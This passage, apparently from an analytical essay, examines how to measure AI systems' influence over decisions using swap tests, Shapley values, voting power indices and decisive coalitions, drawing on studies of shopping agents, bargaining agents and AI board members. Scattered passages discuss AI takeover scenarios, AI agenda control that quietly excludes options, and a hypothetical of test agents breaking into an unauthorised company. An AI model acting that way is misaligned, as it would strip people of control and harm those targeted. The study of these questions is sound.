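The test has a more serious problem if the new model is simply more erratic. A model that shuffled the applications would replace most of the list every time, and the test would record a large effect even though the model had no leaning. A better test runs each combination of model and instruction many times and compares how often each project makes the list. If the canal project appeared in 10% of runs with the town's model and 60% with another, the choice of model would change its chances by 50 percentage points, which is Dahl's measure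 of power applied to the choice of a model.

The instruction's share also depends on how different the alternatives are. Replacing "shortlist the best projects" with "shortlist the worst projects" would change almost everything and make the model look unimportant. The fairest alternatives are probably the instructions other clerks write and the models other towns use. Even then, the result applies only to this model with instructions of this kind. If the town wrote a detailed scoring rule, replacing the model should change the outcome little more than rerunning the same model would, because the model would have few gaps to fill.

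Finally, the test has to measure the outcome that matters. If the youth club's roof is on every shortlist and always wins the grant, the model may greatly change the rest of the shortlist without affecting who gets the money.

### Dividing an effect between an AI system and a clinician

The shortlist involves a single decision, but in many settings people and AI systems take turns and respond to each other. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) studied a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives for twenty rounds or leaves hospital sooner.

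In one simulated case that failed, the clinician had followed a recommendation to put the patient on a ventilator. If the clinician had instead given a drug that raises blood pressure, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. The change could have helped by improving the patient's condition directly or by leading the AI system and the clinician to make better decisions later. To separate the two effects, the researchers calculated what would have happened if only the later decisions had responded to the change, and how much of the total effect would have been lost if the patient's condition had not responded. About 54% of the effect came through the patient's condition and 46% through later decisions, mostly those of the AI system.

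They then examined 8,728 alternative actions in failed cases, each of which would probably have saved the patient. They measured the effect that ran through the AI system's later decisions alone and the effect that ran through the clinician's alone. As with the model and the instruction in the town, these didn't add up to the effect that ran through both, and the gap was as large as 95%. They therefore used the Shapley value. According to a theorem they cite, it is the only method that meets four conditions:

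- The parts add up to the whole.
- A party that contributes nothing gets nothing.
- Parties that contribute equally get equal parts.
- A party's part depends only on what it adds, and never falls when it adds more.

The AI system's part in the outcome grew as the clinician overrode it less often, and the clinician's part was zero when the clinician trusted it completely. The clinician got no credit for being able to override any recommendation, which bears on whether unused control still counts as control. But the researchers set the level of trust themselves, and their method assigns no credit for the decision to trust. If they had varied that decision as they varied other actions, it might have turned out to matter more than any single treatment.

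The study requires a simulator that can show how a case would otherwise have gone. It also relies on assumptions about chance that ordinary records can't confirm, such as that the unobserved causes of different events are independent. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice. The study also didn't vary anyone's instructions, so it separates the AI system's effect from the clinician's but not from the effect of the people who configured the system.

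### Choosing what to compare the system with

The difference an AI system makes can only be judged against what would have been there instead. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) uses a person working alone as the comparison. It calls an error inevitable if the person would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. It illustrates this with an AI system that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays and passes a case to a doctor when it is unsure.

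Of the 158 errors, the doctor would have avoided 73. The other 85 would have happened even if the doctor had decided every case. The system passed only 2 of those 85 cases to the doctor, so it got 83 wrong on its own, though this didn't change the result. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the system and its designers responsible for those 83 errors, because a responsible system would have asked for help. That may be a good standard of conduct, but a measure of influence would count only the 73 avoidable errors. The doctor in this example was a second, stronger image-recognition model, so the numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about doctors.

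They also object that Shapley values can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task. That is a reasonable worry about blame, but a measure of influence should give more credit to a party that makes more difference.

Another possible comparison is with the best that the parties could have done. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. Neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have stopped with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.4. To measure one car's contribution, Mu and Najib assume that any car whose behaviour they have not fixed does whatever makes a crash least likely. The chance of a crash is then:

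- 1 if neither car brakes
- 0.6 if only the second brakes
- 0.2 if only the first brakes
- 0.12 if both brake

The first car's Shapley value is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second car's is 0.24. They sum to 0.88 rather than 1 because a 0.12 chance of a crash was unavoidable. The two cars behaved identically, but the first has a larger value because it was better able to prevent the crash.

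This comparison fits the idea of power as a capacity because it depends on what each party could have done. It also assumes that everyone wanted to avoid the outcome. People can agree that a crash is bad, but they may disagree about whether it is bad to fund the roof instead of the canal. Mu and Najib suggest replacing the minimum with a maximum for desirable outcomes, but somebody would still have to decide whether funding the roof is desirable.

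A third option is to compare the AI system's shortlist with what would have happened if nobody had drawn one up. The committee might have read the first ten applications and ignored the rest, so almost the entire list would count as depending on the system. But there would also have been no grants if the post had not delivered the applications, and nobody credits the post with influence over the grants. This comparison gives a system credit for everything that a mere conduit would also have done.

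The right comparison depends on the question. A town choosing between suppliers should compare models. Someone who wants to know whether people have lost influence needs to compare the system with a particular person. The clerk who used to draw up the list is an obvious candidate for the first few years. After ten years, the clerk may have left and nobody else may know how to do the job, so the comparison would rest on guesses about what a clerk would have done.

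### When any rival would have done the same

Suppose the tester tries every AI system on the market and they all leave out the canal project. Replacing the town's model with any other changes nothing, so its measured part in the omission is zero, as is every other model's. Yet a clerk who read the applications might have put the canal near the top. If so, AI systems as a class decided the matter, although no model had any influence individually.

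If each company compared its own model with its rivals' models and published the result, every report could accurately show an effect close to zero even while AI systems were deciding most grants. The reported effects would shrink as the models became more similar. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models tend to share preferences, which suggests this could happen.

One solution is to measure the influence of AI systems as a class by replacing all of them with people. If that changed 35 points of the shortlist and replacing one model with another changed none, a measure could attribute the 35 points to AI systems in general without dividing them among models. This would be enough to show how much influence people have lost, but it would not help identify the holders of that influence, because "AI systems in general" has no goals or dispositions beyond those the models share.

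Mu and Najib use an older test that gives a different answer. A party counts if it belongs to some group whose choices together guarantee the outcome but would not guarantee it without that party's choice. The town funds only projects on the shortlist, and its model left the canal off. Together these guarantee that the canal gets nothing, but the town's rule alone does not. The town's model therefore counts, whatever its rivals would have done, because the test depends on whether the model itself could have produced another list.

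When three copies of a model decide by majority and always agree, the test also counts each of them, because any two can guarantee the result and one alone can't. Mu and Najib's version of the Shapley value would give each copy a third.

However, this test is too broad to use alone. It would count a clerk who copied the committee chair's list word for word as having influence, because the clerk could have written something else. It identifies who took part in producing an outcome, while the swap test shows whether the outcome would have changed if another party had taken their place. Anyone measuring influence needs both tests and should state which one each figure comes from.

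### What shopping agents buy

The best laboratory evidence of influence that nobody requested comes from a shopping experiment. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked AI systems to buy things from it. They told each system that the customer had no particular requirements and that it should use its judgement about what would suit a typical person. Each page showed eight real products in two rows of four. The categories ranged from staplers to washing machines.

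The models bought different products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it only about 25% of the time. In some categories, a model never bought certain brands. Updating Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview to its official release also shifted sales substantially between products, although the shop and the instruction stayed the same.

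To find out what caused the choices, the researchers randomly varied the position of each product, its price, rating and number of reviews, and labels such as "Sponsored". They then fitted the formula

P(product *j*) = exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)),

where U is a score that adds up the model's weights for all these features. Because the features varied at random, the weights show what caused the choices and not just what accompanied them.

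Some of the weights seem to reflect judgments that the instruction left open. When a product's rating rose by 0.1, the seller could charge Gemini 2.5 Flash about 25% more without losing sales, Claude Sonnet 4 about 33% more, and GPT-4.1 67% more. The customer had not said how much money a little more quality was worth, so the models were deciding that themselves, which resembles the choice between reach and need.

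Other weights are hard to connect with any goal. All three models were more likely to choose products in the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Sales depended heavily on the model, but a preference for a column doesn't serve the customer or anyone else. A system holds influence only if its goals explain the difference it makes, so the position effect would not count, although people may well have lost some control because of it.

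The researchers also varied the instructions. When a prompt named a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models they tested almost always complied. When a prompt told them to put price first, they became much more sensitive to price, but telling them to ignore position made little difference. Instructions can determine some choices almost entirely and barely change other leanings, so a single figure for how much depends on the instructions could be misleading.

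A model's leaning can also give influence to people outside the transaction. The researchers showed a second AI system the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description. This raised the product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying, though in three quarters of cases there was no statistically significant change. A seller who learns what a model responds to can influence what it buys.

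The experiment shows that purchases depend on which model does the shopping, but not how far any model's choices differ from people's, because Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on human shoppers. The models' choices differed so much that at most one model could be close to human behaviour. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers also only tested choices from a single page, without product details, and there were no customers who could return what they didn't like.

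The same design would work for assistants that answer people's political questions or help them write. A tester would randomly give each person one of two models, keep the instructions the same and ask about the person's opinions afterwards. The test should also include a group with no assistant, because otherwise two models with the same political leaning would appear to have no effect.

### Bargaining over real goods

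Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a swap test in ordinary life. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings in an office market. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and an agent with those instructions then haggled with the other agents for a week, during which nobody could intervene. The agents agreed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals people honoured.

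The company secretly ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

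Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than instructions about how to bargain. People who told their agents to be aggressive were not significantly more likely to sell, and they didn't pay less for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that difference was explained by the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The company assigned models at random, but people chose their own bargaining style, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison between styles. An effect may also exist even if it isn't statistically significant among 69 people. The instructions mattered in other ways too, since they determined what was for sale and at what asking price.

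People who had the weaker model didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. People's satisfaction would therefore have been a poor guide to how much the choice of model affected them.

It is less clear that Opus held any influence. It got better prices because it was better at doing what its users wanted. Its goals came from those users, so the extra few dollars look like influence that one employee gained over another by having a better agent. The swap test can't distinguish this from a case in which a model uses its skill for its own ends. To tell the two apart, one has to check which way the results moved and whether a principal wanted them to move that way.

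One purchase was closer to gap-filling. An employee told her agent that it could spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls, which nobody had suggested.

In this pilot study, a company tested its own models on its own volunteers, in a friendly market with little at stake. The study shows that changing the model can change who gets what, but the effect could be much larger or smaller among strangers or firms.

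### Agents on a social network

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people set up the agents and can tell them what to post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the timing of posts to try to separate human-directed behaviour from the agents' own. Agents on the network normally act on a regular schedule, but a person can prompt one at any moment, so posts that break an agent's rhythm are a sign of human involvement. The analysis leaves out comments, because agents often write them in reaction to others.

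A regular posting rhythm shows at most that nobody prompted a particular post. The post's content may still follow a standing instruction, such as a personality that the owner wrote when setting up the agent. Similarly, a town's system that drew up shortlists automatically every January would do so unprompted, but might still be following the clerk's instruction exactly.

There is some evidence that owners' instructions only weakly determine what agents write. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that their writing matched their declared personalities only loosely, and less so the more they interacted. After one of their posts was popular, agents posted more and then drifted further from their declared personalities. So the part of an agent's writing that its owner's instructions don't explain may come partly from other agents' votes rather than from the agent's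 own dispositions.

*Form Without Function* (2026) uses changes to the instructions that the platform gives its agents as something like an unplanned swap test. The number of posts and comments, the amount of spam and the rate of upvotes all changed when the instructions did. Strict limits changed behaviour overnight, but the agents mostly ignored advice. Their flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and similar identities did not change. The paper attributes the features that changed to the instructions and those that persisted to the underlying models.

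The first half of that inference is stronger than the second. Nobody replaced the models while keeping everything else fixed, so the persistent features could also come from software that the agents share or from instructions that never changed. A uniform tone may well be a leaning that nobody asked for, but it had little chance to affect society because, according to the same paper, the agents hardly ever argued and little information left the platform.

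Behaviour that nobody requested could also have serious effects outside a platform. Suppose a group of AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into a real company that nobody had told them to attack. This would be strong evidence that AI systems can change things in the world without a person choosing the change. But unless someone gave other models the same test, it would be hard to tell whether the attack depended on these agents' dispositions or on a test that would have led any sufficiently capable system to do the same.

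## How do the ways of accounting for AI influence differ?

A swap test can show how much of the town's shortlist depends on the AI system, but not whose influence that is. Pass-through, AI-held and human-loss accounting can give people different shares from the same test results because they use different lists of parties and totals.

### Parties and totals

Call all the influence over a set of outcomes 1, leaving aside any chance that has nothing to do with AI. It has four parts:

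- *h* is what people exercise without an AI system.
- *b* passes through AI systems but is borrowed, because a principal wanted the result.
- *o* comes from the systems' own goals and stable dispositions.
- *r* is whatever else the systems change without serving any goal, such as the shopping agents' tendency to buy from a particular column.

| Accounting | Parties on the list | Total | People's share | AI systems' share | Unassigned |
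|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | People and their organisations | 1 | 1 | Not listed | 0 |
| AI-held | People, their organisations and AI systems | h + b + o | (h + b) / (h + b + o) | o / (h + b + o) | 0 |
| Human-loss | People and their organisations | 1 | h + b | Not listed | o + r |

Suppose that *h* is 0.60, *b* is 0.20, *o* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.05. People then have 100% of the influence under pass-through accounting, about 84% under AI-held accounting and 80% under human-loss accounting. The last two figures differ only because AI-held accounting leaves *r* out of its total, since no party on its list holds *r*. If AI-held accounting instead kept the total at 1 and left *r* unassigned, people would have 80% under both.

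The human-loss row is correct only if people used to have all the influence. If the clerk who once drew up the shortlist also left 5% of it to chance, people have lost 15 points, not 20. In general, the loss is B − (h + b), where B is the share people had in the comparison situation.

Pass-through accounting always gives people 100%, so its only interesting result is how they divide it. Person *i*'s share is

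hᵢ + wᵢ(b + o + r),

where the weights wᵢ divide the AI systems' part among their principals and add up to 1. For *b* there is evidence about the weights, because one can find out who wanted the result. For *o* and *r* there is none, because by definition no principal wanted it. One auditor could credit the town and another the developer, and the first would report a powerful town hall where the second reported a powerful software company.

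Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI* explains that directors in Delaware may rely on reports from officers and outside experts, but that an AI system is not a person who can exercise professional judgement. Directors therefore have to rely on the people who use the system and check its output, not on the system itself. Company law thus already uses a form of pass-through accounting that gives more weight to users than to developers, although the rule is about responsibility and not influence.

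*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes two ways people could lose power if a few AI models took over decisions that millions of people now make. Power could concentrate in small groups, or it could diffuse away from humans entirely. Pass-through accounting can record the concentration, but it would have to count the diffusion as a gain for somebody.

At the other extreme, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency by a single number between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people have no meaningful influence. This is the simplest form of human-loss accounting, with no list of who holds influence. The number is conceptual shorthand, and the paper gives no procedure for calculating it. It can still represent a case that an organisation chart would miss, in which people keep their formal authority but lose their effective influence.

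### Two seats on a committee

Suppose the town gives AI systems two of the five seats on its grants committee, which decides by majority vote. The AI systems then hold 40% of the seats, but whether they hold 40% of the influence depends on what determines their votes.

The usual tool for this is a power index. The best known comes from *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik. Imagine that the members come out in support of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose support first gives the proposal a majority. A member's index is

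(number of orders in which the member is pivotal) / (number of possible orders).

The indices always add up to 1. They are the Shapley values of the voting game, which are calculated by averaging over orders. The same method can divide an effect between a model and its instructions.

If the two AI systems choose independently, all five members are in the same position. They can arrive in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, the third to arrive is always pivotal, and each member is third in 24 of them. Each member therefore has 20% of the influence, which gives the two AI systems 40% together. The three remaining people have the same share as before, so only the two who gave up their seats lose influence.

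If the AI systems are copies that always agree, they act as one member with two votes, which leaves only four parties to put in order. This bloc is pivotal if it comes second or third, which happens in half of the orders. If it comes first, its two votes are not yet a majority, and if it comes last, the three people already form one. The AI systems therefore have 50% of the influence and each of the three people has one sixth, so this time the people who kept their seats have lost influence too.

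If one human member directs both AI systems, that member controls three of the five votes and is pivotal in every order, and so has 100% of the influence while the other two people have none.

Finally, suppose both AI systems wait to see how the three people vote and then join the majority. Any two people who agree will win by four votes to one, or by five to nothing if the third agrees as well. The people's votes always decide the outcome, so each AI system's index is zero. Each person's index is one third, as it would be in a committee of three.

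| How the AI systems vote | AI seats | AI systems' index | People's indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2 of 5 | 40% | 20% each |
| As copies that always agree | 2 of 5 | 50% | 16.7% each |
| As one member directs | 2 of 5 | 0% | 100%, 0% and 0% |
| With the majority of the people | 2 of 5 | 0% | 33.3% each |

A headcount gives the same result in every row. Real systems may fall between the rows. If two different models voted as a bloc on 60% of proposals and independently on the rest, their average index would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. If their independent votes matched half the time, the minutes would show them agreeing on 80% of proposals.

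The three ways of accounting agree when the AI systems obey one member or follow the majority. In both cases all the AI systems' influence is borrowed, so people as a whole have 100% of the influence under all three. That total hides a large difference, since the first committee is a dictatorship and the second is a small democracy.

The ways of accounting disagree when the AI systems decide for themselves. When the systems are copies, AI-held accounting assigns them 50% of the influence, and human-loss accounting records that people's share has fallen from 100% to 50%. Pass-through accounting has to assign the 50% to someone who isn't directing the votes. If that share goes to the developer, a company with no seat on the committee is counted as having three times the influence of any person who has one.

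The index doesn't depend on whether a member has goals, so two coins in the two seats would also have 40%. That 40% would belong to *r*, and human-loss accounting would record it the same way as votes by an AI system with a settled preference for reach.

Voting records can't always show who decides for the committee. If one human member directs both AI systems, that member decides everything and all three vote together every time. They also vote together if the member has stopped reading the applications and copies the AI systems, but then the systems decide everything. To distinguish the two cases, a tester could change the member's instructions to the systems and see whether the systems' votes change, or replace the systems and see whether the member's votes change. Dahl's example of Senator Hoey and Senator George raises the same problem, but the AI case is easier to test because an AI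 system can be rerun.

### A real board with an AI member

In September 2025 an AI system called SKAI joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in companies. Marabai (2025) reports in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on the fund's decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, including SKAI. If each has an equal vote and chooses freely, SKAI's index is 12.5%, the same as its share of the seats.

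It is doubtful whether SKAI chooses freely in the relevant sense. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that the system can't sign a ballot and that people have to upload its documents and configure its part in meetings. He suggests that this could amount to delegation, which Kazakh law forbids directors from doing. The law also requires directors to be natural persons, and he worries that somebody might challenge the board's decisions in court. Whether the influence is SKAI's depends on what its operators contribute. An operator who only signs what SKAI recommends is passing on SKAI's vote, but one who configures it to reach a particular answer is casting an extra vote.

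Controlling a second vote can more than double a director's voting power index. Suppose a proposal needs five of the eight votes and one director could make SKAI vote the same way. That director would be pivotal in two sevenths of the possible voting orders, so their index would rise from 12.5% to about 29%. There is no evidence that anyone does this, but the list of directors would not reveal it if someone did.

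The material SKAI analyses could also shape its votes. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), this includes the board's decisions since 2008. If SKAI mostly learned to decide as earlier boards had, it would pass on their habits, much as the town's system might pass on the habits of charities.

### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) approaches the same problem through groups instead of individuals. The report, written for the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its central idea is a decisive coalition, a set of participants who together can settle a decision. A minimal coalition is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left.

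One proposal is to track three things over time: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them. In the grants committee, any three, four or five members can carry a vote, which makes 10 + 5 + 1 = 16 decisive coalitions. When all five members were people, all 16 coalitions consisted entirely of people. After two seats pass to AI systems that choose independently, only one does. The power index shows people keeping 60% of the influence, while the coalition count shows that they can now carry a vote without an AI system only if all three agree.

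The minimal coalitions also distinguish the four situations, provided one counts whoever actually chooses and not just the seats:

| How the AI systems vote | Minimal coalitions |
|---|---|
| Independently | Ten: one of three people, six of two people and an AI system, three of one person and both AI systems |
| As copies that always agree | Four: the three people, or the AI bloc with any one of them |
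| As one member directs | One: that member |
| With the majority of the people | Three: any two people |

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Requiring just one person would do little in a group of five with two AI votes. Two votes aren't a majority, so every decisive coalition already includes at least one person, even when the AI systems are copies with half of the influence. A useful rule would have to set how many people must agree and account for whether they have any real choice.

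The report describes three pathways by which people could lose agency, and the three ways of accounting do not handle them equally well.

Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the town lets software handle all small grants, so they never reach the committee. A power index for the committee would still give its members 100% of the power, because it no longer covers the small grants. Human-loss accounting suits this pathway best, since it can keep those grants in the total and record that people no longer decide them. But if the software only applies a rule the members wrote, the members still hold the influence over those grants.

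AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who is in the decisive groups, as when the committee gives two seats to AI systems. AI-held accounting fits this case if the systems vote according to their own goals, but not if a member directs them. The committee's membership list would show the same enfranchisement in both cases.

AI agenda control means AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide. The town's original shortlist is an example, and any of the three accounts may fit it, depending on how the system produced it. If the system applied the town's written instruction to put need first, the influence passes through to the town. If it followed a preference for reach that no principal chose, it holds some influence itself. If it left out the canal project because the application came last in the file, people have lost influence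 and nobody has gained it.

In the model, these pathways end in a state where a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In most societies, different groups decide taxes, court cases and what the shops sell, but in this end state the same group would decide all of them. In the 2026 RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux describes this as a state in which AI systems are in control and would have to choose to give power back.

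The formal condition can hold without an AI takeover. A human dictator meets it, and so does a five-person committee that requires unanimity for everything, because its only decisive coalition is the whole committee. How worrying the end state is therefore depends on who is in the coalition and how many people it leaves out, which the other metrics would have to show. Even then, someone has to judge whether an AI system in the coalition is a participant or another participant's instrument, because counting coalitions can't settle that.

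### Influence without a vote

Suppose the committee again has five people, and an AI system cuts ten proposals to three before they meet. The system has no vote, so its power index is zero and each person's is 20%.

It can still have a great deal of influence. Suppose the members all rank the ten proposals in the same order and always fund the one they rank highest on the list. A system that knew their ranking could get any of their top eight choices funded by listing it with two proposals they like less. The committee could vote unanimously for its eighth choice without knowing about the seven proposals it would have preferred. A system that chose the three at random would leave out the committee's favourite 70% of the time. In the interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways because people don't know about the options that an AI system has excluded.

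One can extend the index by treating the shortlist as a stage of the decision. The canal project then needs both a place on the list and three votes. If the AI system and the five people are put in random order, the system is pivotal whenever at least three people come before it, so when it is fourth, fifth or sixth. That happens in half of the orders, so the system's index is 50% and each person's is 10%. Shapley and Shubik similarly applied the original index to the United States Congress, where a bill has to pass two chambers.

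Neither 0% nor 50% is quite right. The extended index treats the system as able to veto any proposal, but the system has to let three proposals through. More importantly, if any three members can put a rejected proposal back on the list, they can fund it without the system, and the system's index returns to zero. Like the neorepublican view, the index can't reflect the fact that people have stopped using their control.

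Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the system handles. These measures reflect what people do more directly than a power index does. But a falling override rate could mean either that the members have stopped checking or that the system has become better at finding what they want, as in the committee where the AI systems always joined the majority. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new models would affect human decision-making, and such an audit would have to distinguish between these two explanations.

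AI systems without votes are already common in bodies where few people vote, such as company boards. The United Arab Emirates announced that from January 2026 an AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies and government companies, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that company boards use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. A power index would give all these systems a score of zero because they have no votes. That score is not evidence that they have no influence, since a summary that leaves out an objection can affect a decision as much as a shortlist that leaves out a project. Nobody knows how often this happens.

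### AI systems as functions of people's preferences

Social choice theory can also produce a picture in which AI systems never hold influence. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose treating a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into one collective choice. They write

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y,

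where X is the input, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of *n* stakeholders and Y is the output. In their example, a chatbot helps school students find university courses. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to mention scholarships, and each university wants a prominent place for itself. A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot has to produce an answer that takes all of this into account.

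This model treats an AI system as the rule *f*, not as one of the stakeholders, so the system is a conduit and can't have a share. The AI systems that joined the majority in the grants committee fit this description, because their votes were a function of what three people wanted. The systems that obeyed a single member also fit it, although social choice theorists would call their function dictatorial. A system can therefore be a function of people's preferences without serving people in general.

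Bachmann and colleagues present their model as a recommendation, not a description of current AI systems, which they say often ignore democratic input or give people no way to provide it. They also exclude the developer from the stakeholders, because the developer chooses *f*. Excluding the developer is reasonable for measuring how well a system responds to the public. But the model is incomplete as an account of influence, because it cannot give the developer or the system any credit for the output, however much of it depends on them.

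To see what is missing, one can add the other things that the output depends on:

Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ, M, E),

where M stands for the model's dispositions and E for chance. In the town, X is the set of applications with the clerk's instruction, and the P's might be statements from residents. If none of them mentions reach or need, the preferences don't settle the shortlist, and M and E have to. A tester can extend the swap test to the residents' statements to see how much control they have. The three accountings then differ mainly in who, if anyone, gets credit for the effect of M.

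This dependence would remain even if preferences were perfectly clear, because people disagree. Social choice theorists test rules against axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, and both are possible, the rule should not choose the worse one. Pareto efficiency extends this to cases in which some people prefer an outcome and nobody objects. But if 60 residents want the roof and 40 want the canal, neither axiom favours either project, so a system could satisfy both axioms and still choose between the two groups on its own. The majority criterion would pick the roof, but someone has to decide whether a majority should win when the minority cares much more, and if the residents don't, the system or its developer does.

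An output can also respond to people's preferences without giving them influence. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a system may use what stakeholders tell it to advance a core objective that conflicts with their interests. Suppose the canal volunteers write that they care about the project because it would help the forty families who live along the water. A system that favours projects with wide reach may treat this as evidence that the project serves only forty families, and drop it from the shortlist. The volunteers' statement would then have changed the shortlist, but left them worse off than if they had written nothing.

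This violates the axiom of participation, under which stating a preference should never lead to an outcome the person likes less. Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system breaks such axioms, since no one can expect a complex and partly random system to satisfy them perfectly. They also suggest comparing the system's output with what it produces when it receives no preferences. The town could run the shortlist many times with and without the volunteers' statement, to separate its effect from chance, and check whether the statement made the canal project more or less likely to appear.

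## What does each way of accounting do to a measure of human disempowerment?

If AI-held accounting counts only the influence that somebody holds, people's share and the AI systems' share add up to 100%. Any gain in the AI systems' share would then reduce people's share by arithmetic alone, even if everybody could do as much as before. Whether people have lost something they would miss depends on what kind of power the AI systems have gained.

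### When an AI gain is a human loss

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) examines the argument that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it and one party's gain in power is always another's loss.

The middle step is true only of illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination and which always disempowers somebody. A basketball coach who sets the training schedule with the team's consent, for example, has power over the players without disempowering them. Gaining power-to often disempowers nobody. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do far more, and the patients may be able to do far more too.

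People who expect AI systems to seek power usually mean power-to. They reason that money, computers and energy would help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal would have a reason to acquire them. The argument then switches to power-over, so its conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion could still be true, but supporting it requires showing how the AI systems' power-to would reduce people's power-to.

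Bales avoids calling power zero-sum because adding up gains and losses would require a common unit. AI-held accounting gets its unit by dividing everything by a total, so people's share can fall when nobody has lost anything. Suppose the town bought a system to rank potholes for repair, and nobody had ranked them before. People's share of the town's decisions would fall, although every official could do as much as before.

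### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales describes two forms of disempowerment besides domination. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good everyday life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity as a whole losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity's share of influence over collective outcomes mainly tracks disenfranchisement. That share could stay high in a poor democracy whose citizens can barely feed themselves, and fall almost to zero in a society where everyone lives comfortably. It could also stay high under a dictator, since humanity isn't disenfranchised in this sense as long as one human is in charge.

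AI systems with a great deal of power-to could still cause each of these. Bales explores how by assuming that AI systems acquire this power-to and don't care about people.

AI systems might use their wealth or technology to dominate people, either because human work is useful to them or to stop people from switching them off or building rivals. This is likely only if their abilities fall in a middle range. Weak systems couldn't control people, and vastly superior ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear. Even in the middle range, trade might work better than force, as it often does between countries, because people could fight back with the help of other AI systems. Trade can also be a means of control, but the argument that AI systems would dominate people then needs more steps.

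AI systems could incapacitate people by taking resources they need. A new mining technique may leave more metal for everyone, but the supply of land is limited. Using power can do as much damage as acquiring it, because someone who poisons a forest decides what later generations can do there. How many resources a system would use depends largely on how broad its goals are. A system that advises on one share purchase in the next minute needs few, whereas one that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or methods, could use almost any amount. Many systems with modest goals might also together deprive people of resources.

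Either of these could also leave people disenfranchised, but people can be disenfranchised without either. Bales imagines that people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People might govern themselves as well as ever and still have no say in most of what civilisation does. He leaves it somewhat open whether this is disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on whether it would be bad.

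He considers the case for the most radical outcomes speculative, because it relies on AI systems having enormous abilities and ambitions. Gradual disempowerment can happen without such ambitions, since people themselves hand over the decisions. But the galaxy case still matters for measuring disempowerment, because in it people lose most of their share of influence while still making every decision they used to make.

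### A hundred old decisions and fifty new ones

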